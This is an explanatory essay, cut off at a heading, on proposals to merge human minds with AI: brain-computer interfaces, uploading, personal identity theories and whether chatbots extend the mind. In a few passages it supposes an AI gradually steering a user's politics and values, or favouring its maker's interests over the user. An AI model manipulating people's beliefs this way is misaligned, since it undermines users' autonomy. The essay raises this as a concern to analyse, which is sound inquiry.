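# Merging with AI and living beside superior machine minds: personhood, values and autonomy

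## What does merging with AI mean, and who proposes it?

Merging with AI is the idea that people will join their minds to artificial intelligence and continue as a combination of the two. In the broad sense, it includes any lasting union of a human mind with an AI, whether through an implant, uploading or constant close use. Technologists have discussed it for decades, usually together with the "singularity", a predicted point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can forecast what comes after. Most proponents expect superior machine minds, meaning AIs that reason, plan and persuade far better than any human, and want a way for humanity to live alongside them.

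### Three things called merger

The most familiar version is a brain-computer interface, a device in or on the head that reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer. Some designers also hope to send signals from the computer to the brain. The living brain stays in place and keeps thinking, and the device gives it a new way to communicate with the computer.

Uploading, a far more radical proposal, would copy the pattern of a mind into a computer, where the copy would run as software without a brain. Nobody has done this with a human mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that uploading was "the full-on-crazy version" of merger and that he would love it. The critic Émile Torres recalls the remark in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), an article for *The Nation*, and says Altman has also signed up with Nectome, a start-up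 that offers to preserve customers' brains at death for later uploading. Torres doubts that ordinary people would ever get the chance to upload their minds, since somebody has to own the computers on which those minds would run.

A person could also merge with AI through conversation, without surgery or a brain scan. They would talk with an AI throughout the day, trying out plans on it and asking it what to make of a quarrel or a contract, until its replies became a regular part of their thinking. In his short 2017 post *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merger had begun a few years earlier, because phones direct what people do and when, feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think.

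The technologist Alex Hudson (2017) disagreed within days, "pretty convinced" that no merge had started. Hudson also objected that Altman had changed the subject from the singularity, a theory about machines improving beyond prediction, to a merge in which human intelligence speeds up too, "which assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Much of the dispute is about how loose a union can be and still count as a merger. Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of merger, told Fortune (2013) that smartphones were already "brain extenders". By that standard, using a library is also a modest merger. Conversation with an AI is closer to a merger than either, because the AI replies with reasons fitted to the person asking.

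### The proponents' reasons

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, told the radio programme Science Friday in 2013 that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter. He estimated that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 300 million "pattern recognizers", and predicted that in the 2030s devices as small as blood cells would enter the brain and connect it to extra capacity in the cloud. He argued that the last time our ancestors gained neocortex, *Homo sapiens* was the result. He has kept 2045 as his date for the singularity, which a 2024 profile in TIME describes as the moment when humans merge with AI through brain interfaces. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by then, and compared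 the change to having a phone in your brain. In an older interview with WNYC Studios, he said that the non-biological part of this hybrid intelligence would come to predominate.

Kurzweil's dates rest on exponential trends in computing. The magazine Nautilus objects that he treats progress as a straight line, when the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. AI has advanced at least as fast as he expected, so the objection is weak there. It is much stronger for his predictions about the brain, because nothing resembling the blood-cell gateways he expects in the 2030s exists, and that decade is close.

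Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 to help people keep pace with AI. If AI is going to outstrip people, he wants it attached to them, so that its gains are theirs. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, quotes with approval a 2017 interview in which Musk said that under "tight symbiosis" the AI would no longer be "other". It would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older circuits that deal in emotion and drives. The comparison is partly convincing, because nobody experiences their own capacity to plan as foreign. But it assumes that the new layer would serve the old ones. The cortex grew up in the same body as the limbic system and lives or dies with it, while a company trains an AI separately, for its own purposes.

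Altman wrote that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, since only one can have what it wants. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team, with each member caring about the others' well-being. The alternative he described is that humans serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", starting it up and then fading into a side branch of evolution.

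That reasoning fits some kinds of merger better than others. An upload or a very close implant might leave no second party to fight with. Friendship with a chatbot still leaves two parties, and it prevents conflict only if the AI cares about the human in return, which someone who fears a conflict between species would doubt.

Newer advocates worry less about war than about being left behind. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that people will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" without some fusion of man and machine. Alex Blania, who founded the start-up Merge Labs with Altman and others, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that a device that helps people imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence) because it would make the technology meaningful to them.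 According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), investors anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

### What exists in late 2026

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that plans movement. When Arbaugh thinks of where he wants the cursor to go, software interprets the firing of neurons near the threads and moves it there. In *The Merge*, a profile for *Life* magazine, Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does. It carries signals out of Arbaugh's brain to move a cursor, but he still reads a chatbot's replies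 on a screen.

More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it launch LINK, which it calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and restores neither movement nor natural speech. Neuralink's rival Paradromics reported in September 2026 that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used an implant to speak in real time, choosing her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

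Reading the brain from outside the skull is harder, and one of the strongest results is Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2. Zhang, Levy and colleagues presented it in June 2026 in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. Nine volunteers typed for ten hours each, producing 22,000 sentences in total, while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. The system turns those signals into characters and then words, and a language model uses context to choose a likely sentence. On average, it got 39% of words wrong. For the best participant, half the sentences had at most one wrong word.

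The system does far better than earlier non-invasive ones, but its practical limits are severe. The scanner fills a room, and the models produce output only after a typing session ends, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). The same article cites recent surgical work that reached 92% accuracy on sentences. The system also learns from people who can type, which its intended beneficiaries cannot do. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), a paper on a contest in decoding speech from brain scans, says there is "currently no clear path" from typing-based decoding to patients who cannot move their fingers.

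The start-ups that talk most openly about merger are at an earlier stage still:

- Merge Labs announced $252 million of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. Its founders want to read neurons with ultrasound, helped by proteins that would make the neurons' activity easier to detect. Core Memory found that most of the necessary technology does not yet exist in usable form, including any gene therapy that could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain.
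- Conduit is training models to turn thoughts into text from non-invasive recordings. Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI to join it in July 2026, places the work in its "GPT-2 era", after a language model from 2019 that wrote fluently and often made little sense.
- Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is experimenting on mice and that the cap on show was a mock-up that did not work.

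Both Meta and Conduit report that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further step of improvement takes several times as much recording as the last. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford to record thousands of hours, but more recording won't capture what the sensors miss. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to steer a cursor but far too little to follow a thought spread across the whole brain. Aleph has an interest in making this argument because it is building an ultrasound alternative, but Merge Labs' founders chose ultrasound for much the same reason.

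No device yet joins a human mind to an AI's reasoning. The AI in these systems works out what a person is trying to type, say or point at, but does not help them decide what to think. Talking with an AI, by contrast, requires only a phone, and more than a billion people already use AI.

### Person, identity and autonomy

Arguments about merging with AI quickly go wrong when "the same person" means several things at once, so it helps to define a few terms first.

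A **person**, as we use the word here, is a being that can reason, is aware of itself as living through time, and can answer for what it does. If a dog eats the neighbours' dinner, its owner apologises and pays, because only the owner is a person.

**Numerical identity** means being the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. A grandmother is the same human being as the toddler she once was, though the two have little in common. Similarity is a different relation, since twins can look alike enough to be mistaken for each other and still be two people.

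**Narrative identity** is a person's sense of who they are, held together by their values, memories and life story. A nurse who retires after forty years may say that she no longer knows who she is. She is still the same person, but she can't see how her present life continues her story.

**Autonomy** means governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values. A student who gives up meat because he has thought about how farms treat animals and objects to it is acting autonomously. He is acting much less autonomously if he gives it up only to stop his flatmates from mocking him.

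### Two different worries

One fear about merging with AI is that it would end the person or turn them into something else. Uploading raises this fear most sharply. Even if the copy wakes with all the person's memories, convictions and values intact, it is an open question whether the person survived the procedure or died and left only a close replica. Philosophers' theories of identity give conflicting answers.

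The other fear is that an AI could change a person's values without any procedure. Suppose a woman talks with a superior machine mind every day for ten years, and by the end has changed her politics, her faith and most of her friends. Nobody would doubt that she is numerically the same individual, but people would want to know whether she reached her new views through her own judgment or the AI led her to them. Altman described a small-scale version of this in 2017, when he admitted that he found it very hard to resist being steered by the algorithms on his phone.

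An implant could combine the two fears. Bashkansky imagines that in 2027 a headband will pick up her half-formed thoughts, and a model will work out which instructions she probably has in mind, partly from the kinds of things she tends to say, and send them without waiting for her to check. By 2035 she expects the AI's contributions to reach her as "flashes of intuition". Today a chatbot's advice appears on a screen, so readers know it isn't their own thought and can argue with it or close the window. A hunch doesn't show where it came from. Musk considers it an advantage of symbiosis that the AI would stop being "other", but people currently rely on that separateness to tell which of their ideas came from the machine.

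## Would someone who merged with an AI still be the same person?

The answer depends on what makes anyone the same person over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* uses the example of a child in an old class photograph. Something makes it true that you were that child and not the one next to her. It could be your memories, your brain, your living body or a soul. In ordinary life these stay together, so it hardly matters which of them makes you the same person, but merging with an AI could separate them.

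The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man named Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. They replace another 1% each month until, after 100 months, no living brain tissue remains. Dave tells the same stories throughout and notices no change. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe a commercial package called Merge, on sale in 2045, that enhances a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Dave's circuits change only the material he thinks with, whereas Merge would also change how its customers think.

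No surgeon can do anything like this today. Neuralink's implant replaces no brain tissue, so anyone who believes that people persist at all will agree that Noland Arbaugh is the same person he was before his operation. Philosophers disagree about cases like Dave's. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 34% leaned towards a psychological account of identity, 17% towards a biological one and 12% towards the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter, 38% called the result survival and 31% called it death. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder problem of identity than bodily transfers of that sort.

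### Consciousness is a separate question

A circuit might do everything a piece of brain does yet produce no experience. Dave would then still complain of toothache after he had stopped feeling any. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Biological theorists of consciousness expect this result because they think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts are organised, whatever they are made of, so they expect Dave's experience to continue.

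Chalmers sides with the functionalists and argues by elimination. If Dave's consciousness ended, it would either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many. A sudden end would mean that one neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a full mental life and none. Fading would mean that Dave at month 50 might see in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes too strange to believe. His case against fading is weaker, since some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind. But those patients' behaviour shows that they can't see, while Dave would still behave as he did before the replacements.

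Schneider has proposed a "chip test" to find out whether a chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace tissue that supports some aspect of consciousness with a chip, and researchers would look for signs that the patient had lost that aspect. If the patient said that all the colours had gone, that would be good evidence that the chip had failed. A report of no change would be much weaker evidence of success, because a chip that reproduced every output of the old tissue would also reproduce that report.

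Even if the circuits sustain experience and someone conscious wakes up after the hundredth operation, that person might not be Dave, just as a perfect twin of Dave would not be Dave. Chalmers points out that anyone who killed him and spared his perfect twin would still have killed him.

### Psychological continuity

The most popular theories hold that a person's survival depends on their psychology. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which still dominates the subject, starts with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or still holding a belief. **Connectedness** is the holding of these connections, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if at least half as many connections hold over a day as in nearly everyone's life. **Continuity** is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*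 (Weir, 2024) explains that the connections must also be causal. A stranger whose memories happened to match yours would not be continuous with you.

For example, suppose a woman has 1,000 memories, beliefs and intentions at thirty, and each year she loses 10% of those that remain. She has 900 left at thirty-one and 478 at thirty-seven, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. She also forms new ones, so any two neighbouring years share 90%. The chain from thirty to thirty-seven is unbroken, although she has less than half of the same memories, beliefs and intentions at thirty-seven as she had at thirty.

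This is why theorists base identity on continuity rather than connectedness. If the woman at thirty is the same person as the woman at thirty-four, who is the same person as the woman at thirty-seven, then the woman at thirty must be the same person as the woman at thirty-seven. Connectedness doesn't carry over like that. In the example, it is 66% across the first four years and 73% across the next three, but only 48% across all seven.

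Dave passes this test easily, since he loses only what he would have forgotten anyway. Merge customers are a harder case. Suppose the upgrades raised their yearly loss to 30%. They would keep less than half after two years (0.7² = 0.49) and 17% after five, but the chain would hold because each year would preserve 70% of the one before. If the clinic installed all the upgrades in one night, they would drop to the same 17% in a single step, which would break the chain. It is hard to believe that whether a customer survives could depend on the clinic's timetable when she ends up much the same either way.

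### Patternism and Schneider's argument

Ray Kurzweil holds a computational version of the psychological theory, known as patternism. Because his body constantly exchanges its molecules, he likens himself to the shape that water keeps as it rushes past rocks. Patternists think you are the algorithm your brain computes, including your senses, memory, attention and reasoning. On this view, Dave survives all 100 operations because his pattern does. He would also survive if technicians scanned his brain in an afternoon and ran the result on a computer, which is why the theory appeals to people who hope to upload their minds.

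Susan Schneider attacks it in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. Her example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting a new life, and when the scan ends he is still lying there with the tumour. Schneider's argument runs as follows:

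1. If patternism is true, anyone who has Jake's computational pattern is Jake.
2. After the scan, both the man in the scanner and the android have that pattern.
3. Both would therefore be Jake. But they are two individuals, and one individual cannot be two.
4. So sharing a pattern is not enough to make someone Jake.
5. People also trace an unbroken path through space and time. If we add this requirement, Jake is the man who leaves the laboratory on foot and boards a spaceship for the moon. The android could be Jake only if he had jumped instantly from one place to another.
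6. Uploading by scan always involves such a jump, so nobody survives it.

A patternist might reply that Jake is the pattern itself, and that a pattern can be in two places at once, as *Moby-Dick* can be in two libraries. The philosopher Eric Olson answers in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a pattern cannot change, just as the number seventeen cannot. Jake does change, since he falls asleep, wakes up and feels his heart sink, so at most he is something that has the pattern. That seems right, and it leaves pure patternism with little support.

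The demand for an unbroken path is easier to resist, because there are other ways to rule out one person becoming two. Parfit added a non-branching clause, under which you survive as a future person who is continuous with you only if there is just one such person. A single upload could then be you, but if there were two, neither could. Olson objects that this would make a harmless brain scan fatal. If Martians secretly scanned you now and built a copy, you would cease to exist and a new person would have your body.

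Closest-continuer theorists avoid that result by ranking the candidates. While the man in the scanner is alive, he is Jake, and if the scan kills him, the android is. Whether the android is Jake then depends on what happens to someone else. David Lewis offered a stranger solution, in which two people had shared a single body all along, until the scan. Olson compares them to railway lines that use the same track before they diverge. Lewis avoids the contradiction, but he has to allow that any number of people may be sharing your body now.

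Olson also describes a **duplication problem**, which arises even when there is only one copy. Suppose the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of the philosopher's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. Its members want to question a replica, to spare the real man more suffering. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. If copying the information transferred the person, there would be no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and making someone just like him.

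Schneider concludes that the path requirement rules out "any kind of uploading". That is too strong if it includes Dave, whose brain never makes a jump because it stays in his skull and keeps working while its parts change. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, agrees that replacing neurons in place preserves the path, but argues that the new material still poses a problem. Olson grants that gradual uploading may escape the copying problems, since it is hard to construct a version that leaves a second Dave.

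### Does it help to go slowly?

Chalmers argues that Dave survives. After one month he is surely still Dave, and each later Dave is the same person as the one a month before. Identity carries over from step to step, so the man with the silicon brain is Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say in which month Dave died or, if the neurons are replaced one at a time, which replacement killed him. But people ordinarily lose neurons without dying. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout, and that a single stream of consciousness is very strong evidence of a single person.

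Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits do the work of the tissue they replace, but that difference helps Chalmers only if preserving the function preserves the person, which is what he set out to prove. An unbroken stream of experience doesn't settle the question either, because the stream might begin as Dave's and end as someone else's. These objections are fair, and Chalmers' argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that identity depends on living tissue or a soul. But people who hold those views accept that the body's normal turnover of matter is harmless, so they still need to explain why silicon is different.

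If slow replacement is safe, faster replacement may seem safe too. Chalmers shortens the process from months to hours, then to seconds, and finally replaces the whole brain at once, which looks very like killing Dave and building a copy. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) conclude that either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy preserve the person or neither does. They estimate that replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no faster speed at which survival could plausibly turn into death.

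Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the distinction with an account of how ordinary things persist. A tree survives the slow replacement of its cells, but replacing them all in an instant would create a new tree. In Weber's view, a thing persists when its earlier states cause its later ones, which philosophers call immanent causation. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it belongs to the thing.

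He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97 parts are settled after ten units. At five per unit, 85 are settled, and at ten per unit, 70 are. If someone replaces all 100 at once, none are settled, and nothing in the old object directly produces the next state of the new one.

The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to settle in or how high the figure has to stay for a person to survive. Weber accepts that there would be borderline cases, as there are for trees and cars, though it is much harder to accept that you might neither clearly survive nor clearly die. His account is still the best available reason to think that Dave might survive his operations while Jake's android is only a copy.

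### Brains and animals

Brain-based materialists hold that you are the matter that does your thinking. Turner and Schneider take this to mean that thought cannot move to a different material, so Dave dies once too little of his living brain is left, though neither he nor his family would notice. Weber thinks instead that a brain could slowly turn from tissue into silicon and remain the same organ. Whether Dave survives therefore depends on whether a brain has to be made of living cells. The theory is appealing because it is hard to imagine surviving the destruction of your brain, but that does little to settle the question.

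Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker believed that if gadgets gradually replaced all her parts, she would be the resulting machine. Olson (2008) disagrees in *Replies* because he thinks Baker is an organism and no organism could become an inorganic machine. But Dave's surgeons replace only his brain. Weber points out that, on the standard biological view, the brain is not essential to the organism. An animalist can therefore allow that Dave survives as a living body with a silicon brain. If the body later died, Dave would be dead, even if the silicon brain still produced speech. Similarly, a Merge customer whose mind had moved to the cloud would be the living body left behind.

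Many people find that very hard to accept. Francescotti (2021) notes that it is tempting to believe we could survive slow replacement by inorganic parts. *Personal Identity and the Self* (Madden, 2024) explains the classic objection, which involves brain transplants. If your brain were moved into a new body, it seems that you could go with it, while the animal would stay behind. Animalists reply that there is an animal in your chair and it appears to be thinking your thoughts. If you are something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. Olson admits that the same reasoning creates a problem for him, since his head seems to think too. He is inclined to answer that there is strictly no such thing as his head, and says this is the part he likes least.

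Given this disagreement, Turner and Schneider advise people who suspect that the brain theory may be true not to replace brain tissue, and to let AI devices supplement an intact brain instead. They also want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the identity dispute, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. The advice about tissue is sound for healthy people, because following it would mean giving up some enhancement if the brain theory is false, but would save their lives if it is true.

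### Parfit and the no-self view

On the no-self view, which has both Buddhist and Humean versions, there are thoughts and experiences but nobody who has them. Dave does not survive his operations, just as nobody survives a night's sleep. Turner and Schneider note that someone who believes this could still choose enhancement, perhaps to increase the happiness of future beings, but not to save themselves, which would be most people's reason. The view is also hard to reconcile with wrongdoing. Coseru describes a school of Buddhist Personalists who objected that without a self there could be no killing, because there would be no killer or victim. It would also seem odd to say that no one had been harmed if a careless surgeon ruined Dave's fortieth operation.

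Parfit's position is less drastic. He accepted that people exist, but thought their survival consists only in physical and psychological continuities. Weir compares asking whether someone is the same person after a partial brain replacement to asking whether England was the same nation after 1066. On this view, once we know what continued and what didn't, we only have to decide whether to use the word "same".

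Parfit went on to argue that identity is not what matters. Suppose uploading you to one computer would preserve you. If technicians also upload you to a second computer, both uploads have an equal claim to be you, so neither is. But the first upload is just as it would have been without the second, and Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that you had reason to want continuity, which you can have without identity.

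Ernest Sosa thinks Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. He argues that someone who values cubes, and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces, should start to value those solids. Likewise, if identity turns out to be non-branching continuity, we should value non-branching continuity. Weir replies with the example of someone who treasures amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness. When they learn that it is only violet quartz, they may reasonably care about it less. The amethyst is the better comparison for anyone who has always pictured survival as something deeper than a chain of memories, as most people probably have.

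Weir argues that this creates a dilemma for enthusiasts of uploading. They want to upload because they expect to be there to enjoy the result, and that kind of concern makes most sense if identity is a deep fact. But they think uploading can work because identity is only a matter of continuity. If Parfit is right, they cannot consistently keep both the concern and the belief. Parfit also thought that our concern for a future person should weaken as our psychological connections to that person weaken. A Merge customer who would keep 17% of her present psychology therefore has much less reason than Dave has to care about the resulting person, and the more an enhancement changes her, the less reason she has to want it.

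Olson doubts that uploading preserves even what matters. He imagines kidnappers who scan his brain, create a computer person just like him, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. He would choose the computer person without hesitation, but he should be indifferent if copying preserves what matters. This argument is persuasive about copies but has little force against gradual replacement, where there is no second person to choose. If Dave learned before his first operation that he would be in agony after the last one, he would probably be frightened for himself.

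### Beliefs supplied by an AI

Dave's circuits only do what his neurons did, but a real AI implant might contribute new ideas, as Bashkansky hopes. Christophe Facal argues in *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization* that such a device could preserve memory and still weaken connectedness. An AI that reliably stored and returned your memories would keep the memory link intact. But if it also produced beliefs and intentions that you adopted without reflection, they would not depend on your earlier mental states in the way connectedness requires.

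Facal therefore proposes two changes to the psychological theory. First, memories should count whether neurons or a machine stores them. Second, connectedness should depend on endorsement rather than causation alone, so a stable structure of beliefs, reasons and intentions must last, and a single agent must endorse it.

But people actively endorse very few of their beliefs. Hardly anyone has reflected on whether the floor will hold them or whether other people have minds. Children take thousands of beliefs from their parents without examining them, yet remain the same individuals as they grow up. If personal continuity depended only on examined beliefs, most people would have little of it even without an implant, and a baby would have none.

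Facal could answer that he asks for a stable structure, and that a belief fits into it if the person would endorse it when asked. That settles the minimum requirement, but it also admits almost any belief a persuasive AI suggests, because someone whose standards the AI had gradually shaped would approve of its suggestions. He could instead require that the belief pass the standards she had before she got the implant. But then a sincere religious conversion, or a good university course that changed how she weighs evidence, would also count against her survival as the same person.

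Endorsement looks like the wrong test for numerical identity. A woman who has absorbed a hundred opinions from her implant may have been badly misled, but she hasn't died. Endorsement works better as a test for narrative identity, where it matters whether she takes an active part in forming her own story. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, wearable cameras whose pictures software can arrange into the story of a life. They suggest that people who rely on these devices may have less reason to work out their own story, and so leave the software to tell it for them.

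## Can a machine become part of someone's mind or self?

Unlike the silicon in Dave's skull, most AI runs outside the body, on a phone or a distant server. Some philosophers think it could still be part of the user's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's thinking and beliefs can lie partly in the objects they use.

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same work outside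 the skull.

They generalise this into the **parity principle**: something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking were it done inside.

Clark and Chalmers's most famous example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was available in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too, because the information was available in his notebook. They then imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down "51st Street" by mistake. Twin Otto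 walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends into the notebook, and that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. But someone who is sure that a notebook is not a memory can reverse the comparison. If Inga had to read a tiny page in her head to find the museum, they might say that she had no memory of the address either. The parity principle requires treating the two cases alike, but it doesn't specify which one to start from.

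### Would a chatbot pass the test?

Clark and Chalmers picked out several features of Otto's notebook that make it a good candidate for being part of his mind, because they didn't want everything a person consults to count. A chatbot has some of these features.

**Availability.** Otto rarely acts on a matter his notebook covers without consulting it. A chatbot that is on the user's phone all day doesn't meet this condition if she only asks it about a rash twice a year. Someone who runs every plan and difficult email past it would meet the condition for plans and emails. An occasional server failure wouldn't matter, since Inga also loses access to her memory when asleep or drunk.

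**Easy access.** Otto only has to turn to the right page of his notebook. A chatbot is also easy to consult because it replies within seconds, but its answer on Friday may differ from its answer on Monday. Otto could believe that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because the address was already in the notebook. When a user asks a chatbot whether she should forgive her sister, it produces its answer only then, so it might take part in her thinking about the quarrel, but it can't have been storing her opinion.

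Otto automatically endorses what he finds in his notebook. Some people treat a chatbot's answers the same way, but it is much less clear that they should.

Clark and Chalmers also mention that Otto accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether a belief must have been accepted in the past, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. This condition matters a lot for chatbots. If a user tells a chatbot her shoe size and her views on capital punishment, and it later repeats them, it works much like Otto's notebook. But when it gives her a new argument about capital punishment, it offers something she has never accepted.

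In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for being part of a user's mind, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now rely on computers that heavily, but trust is still a problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended", because a careful person checks its answers, whereas Otto does not fact-check his notebook. A user who accepts whatever the chatbot produces meets the trust condition for an extended mind but gives up her chance to catch its mistakes. If she checks its answers, she can catch them, but she is then treating the chatbot as an adviser.

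This dilemma is less severe for routine facts. Inga trusts her memory by default but would start to doubt it if she reached 53rd Street and found a car park. A chatbot user could trust it on spelling and train times but check its answers about her medicines. Clark and Chalmers allow for such partial trust when they suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might store someone's beliefs about their favourite meals. But a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong, so its users may not get the sense of doubt that usually comes with a faint memory.

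If an AI were more accurate, it would be more reasonable to accept its facts without checking. The dilemma would remain for advice about how to live or vote, because an accurate AI could still favour its maker's interests. Otto's notebook changes only when somebody writes in it, but if a chatbot really held part of a user's beliefs, the company that runs it could also change those beliefs overnight with a software update.

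Clark himself does not count every dependable store of information as an extension. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They cut 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, into short passages. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and passes them to a language model along with the question. They concluded that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended AI system, even though the database looks much like a notebook for the model.

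Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes stricter tests for when an AI has become part of a person's thinking. The person and the AI must adapt to each other for at least six months, until losing that particular AI would hurt her performance more than switching to an equivalent tool would. The AI must also take part in what she actually decides and does. Finally, it must perform the mental function about as well as she did alone, and judges must be unable to tell its work from hers. Zhao writes the performance requirement as

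φ(c, A) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(c, H)

where φ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the AI (A) or the human (H) performs a function c, and δ is the shortfall we are willing to tolerate. If a woman scores 0.8 at planning her week and δ is 0.1, the AI has to score at least 0.72.

These tests are much easier to apply than an appeal to trust, but they suit an AI that imitates its user, and an AI is less likely to pass the more it can add to the user's thinking. A superior machine mind, for example, would easily reach 0.72 but fail the blind comparison, because its plans would be visibly better than hers.

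### Causing a thought and being part of it

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse causing a thought with being part of it. An oven makes bread rise, but it isn't part of the bread. In the same way, the notebook could cause Otto to think of 53rd Street while all the thinking happened in his head. Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have a meaning of their own, whereas ink marks have meaning only because people agree to read them in a certain way.

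Defenders reply that their argument rests on more than causal contact. Otto's notebook entry does what a memory does, since it stays ready for use and guides where he walks, whereas an oven does nothing that flour does. Defenders can also point out that people think with conventional symbols inside their heads. Someone who solves a puzzle by picturing a Venn diagram is thinking, even though overlapping circles stand for shared members only by convention. A critic could answer that the real thinking is the person's interpretation of the picture.

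In a doctoral thesis on the dispute, O'Regan concludes that arguments about this kind of meaning cannot settle which things are part of thinking and which only make it possible, and that neither side has a decisive argument left. O'Regan thinks defenders would do better to find another mark of the mental, perhaps in enactivism, which does not treat the mind as a store of representations.

The objection is stronger against AI than against notebooks. Suppose a chatbot works out which of two job offers would suit a user better. A lot of reasoning has happened outside her head, but if it counts as thinking, it may be the chatbot's rather than hers. This question doesn't arise with a notebook, because a notebook doesn't reason. Clark and Chalmers accept that one partner in a very interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, but it seems more natural to say that the couple have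 two minds and share the work. The same description fits most uses of a superior machine mind, because it reaches conclusions that the user could not have reached and may not be able to follow.

### AI extenders and borrowed intentions

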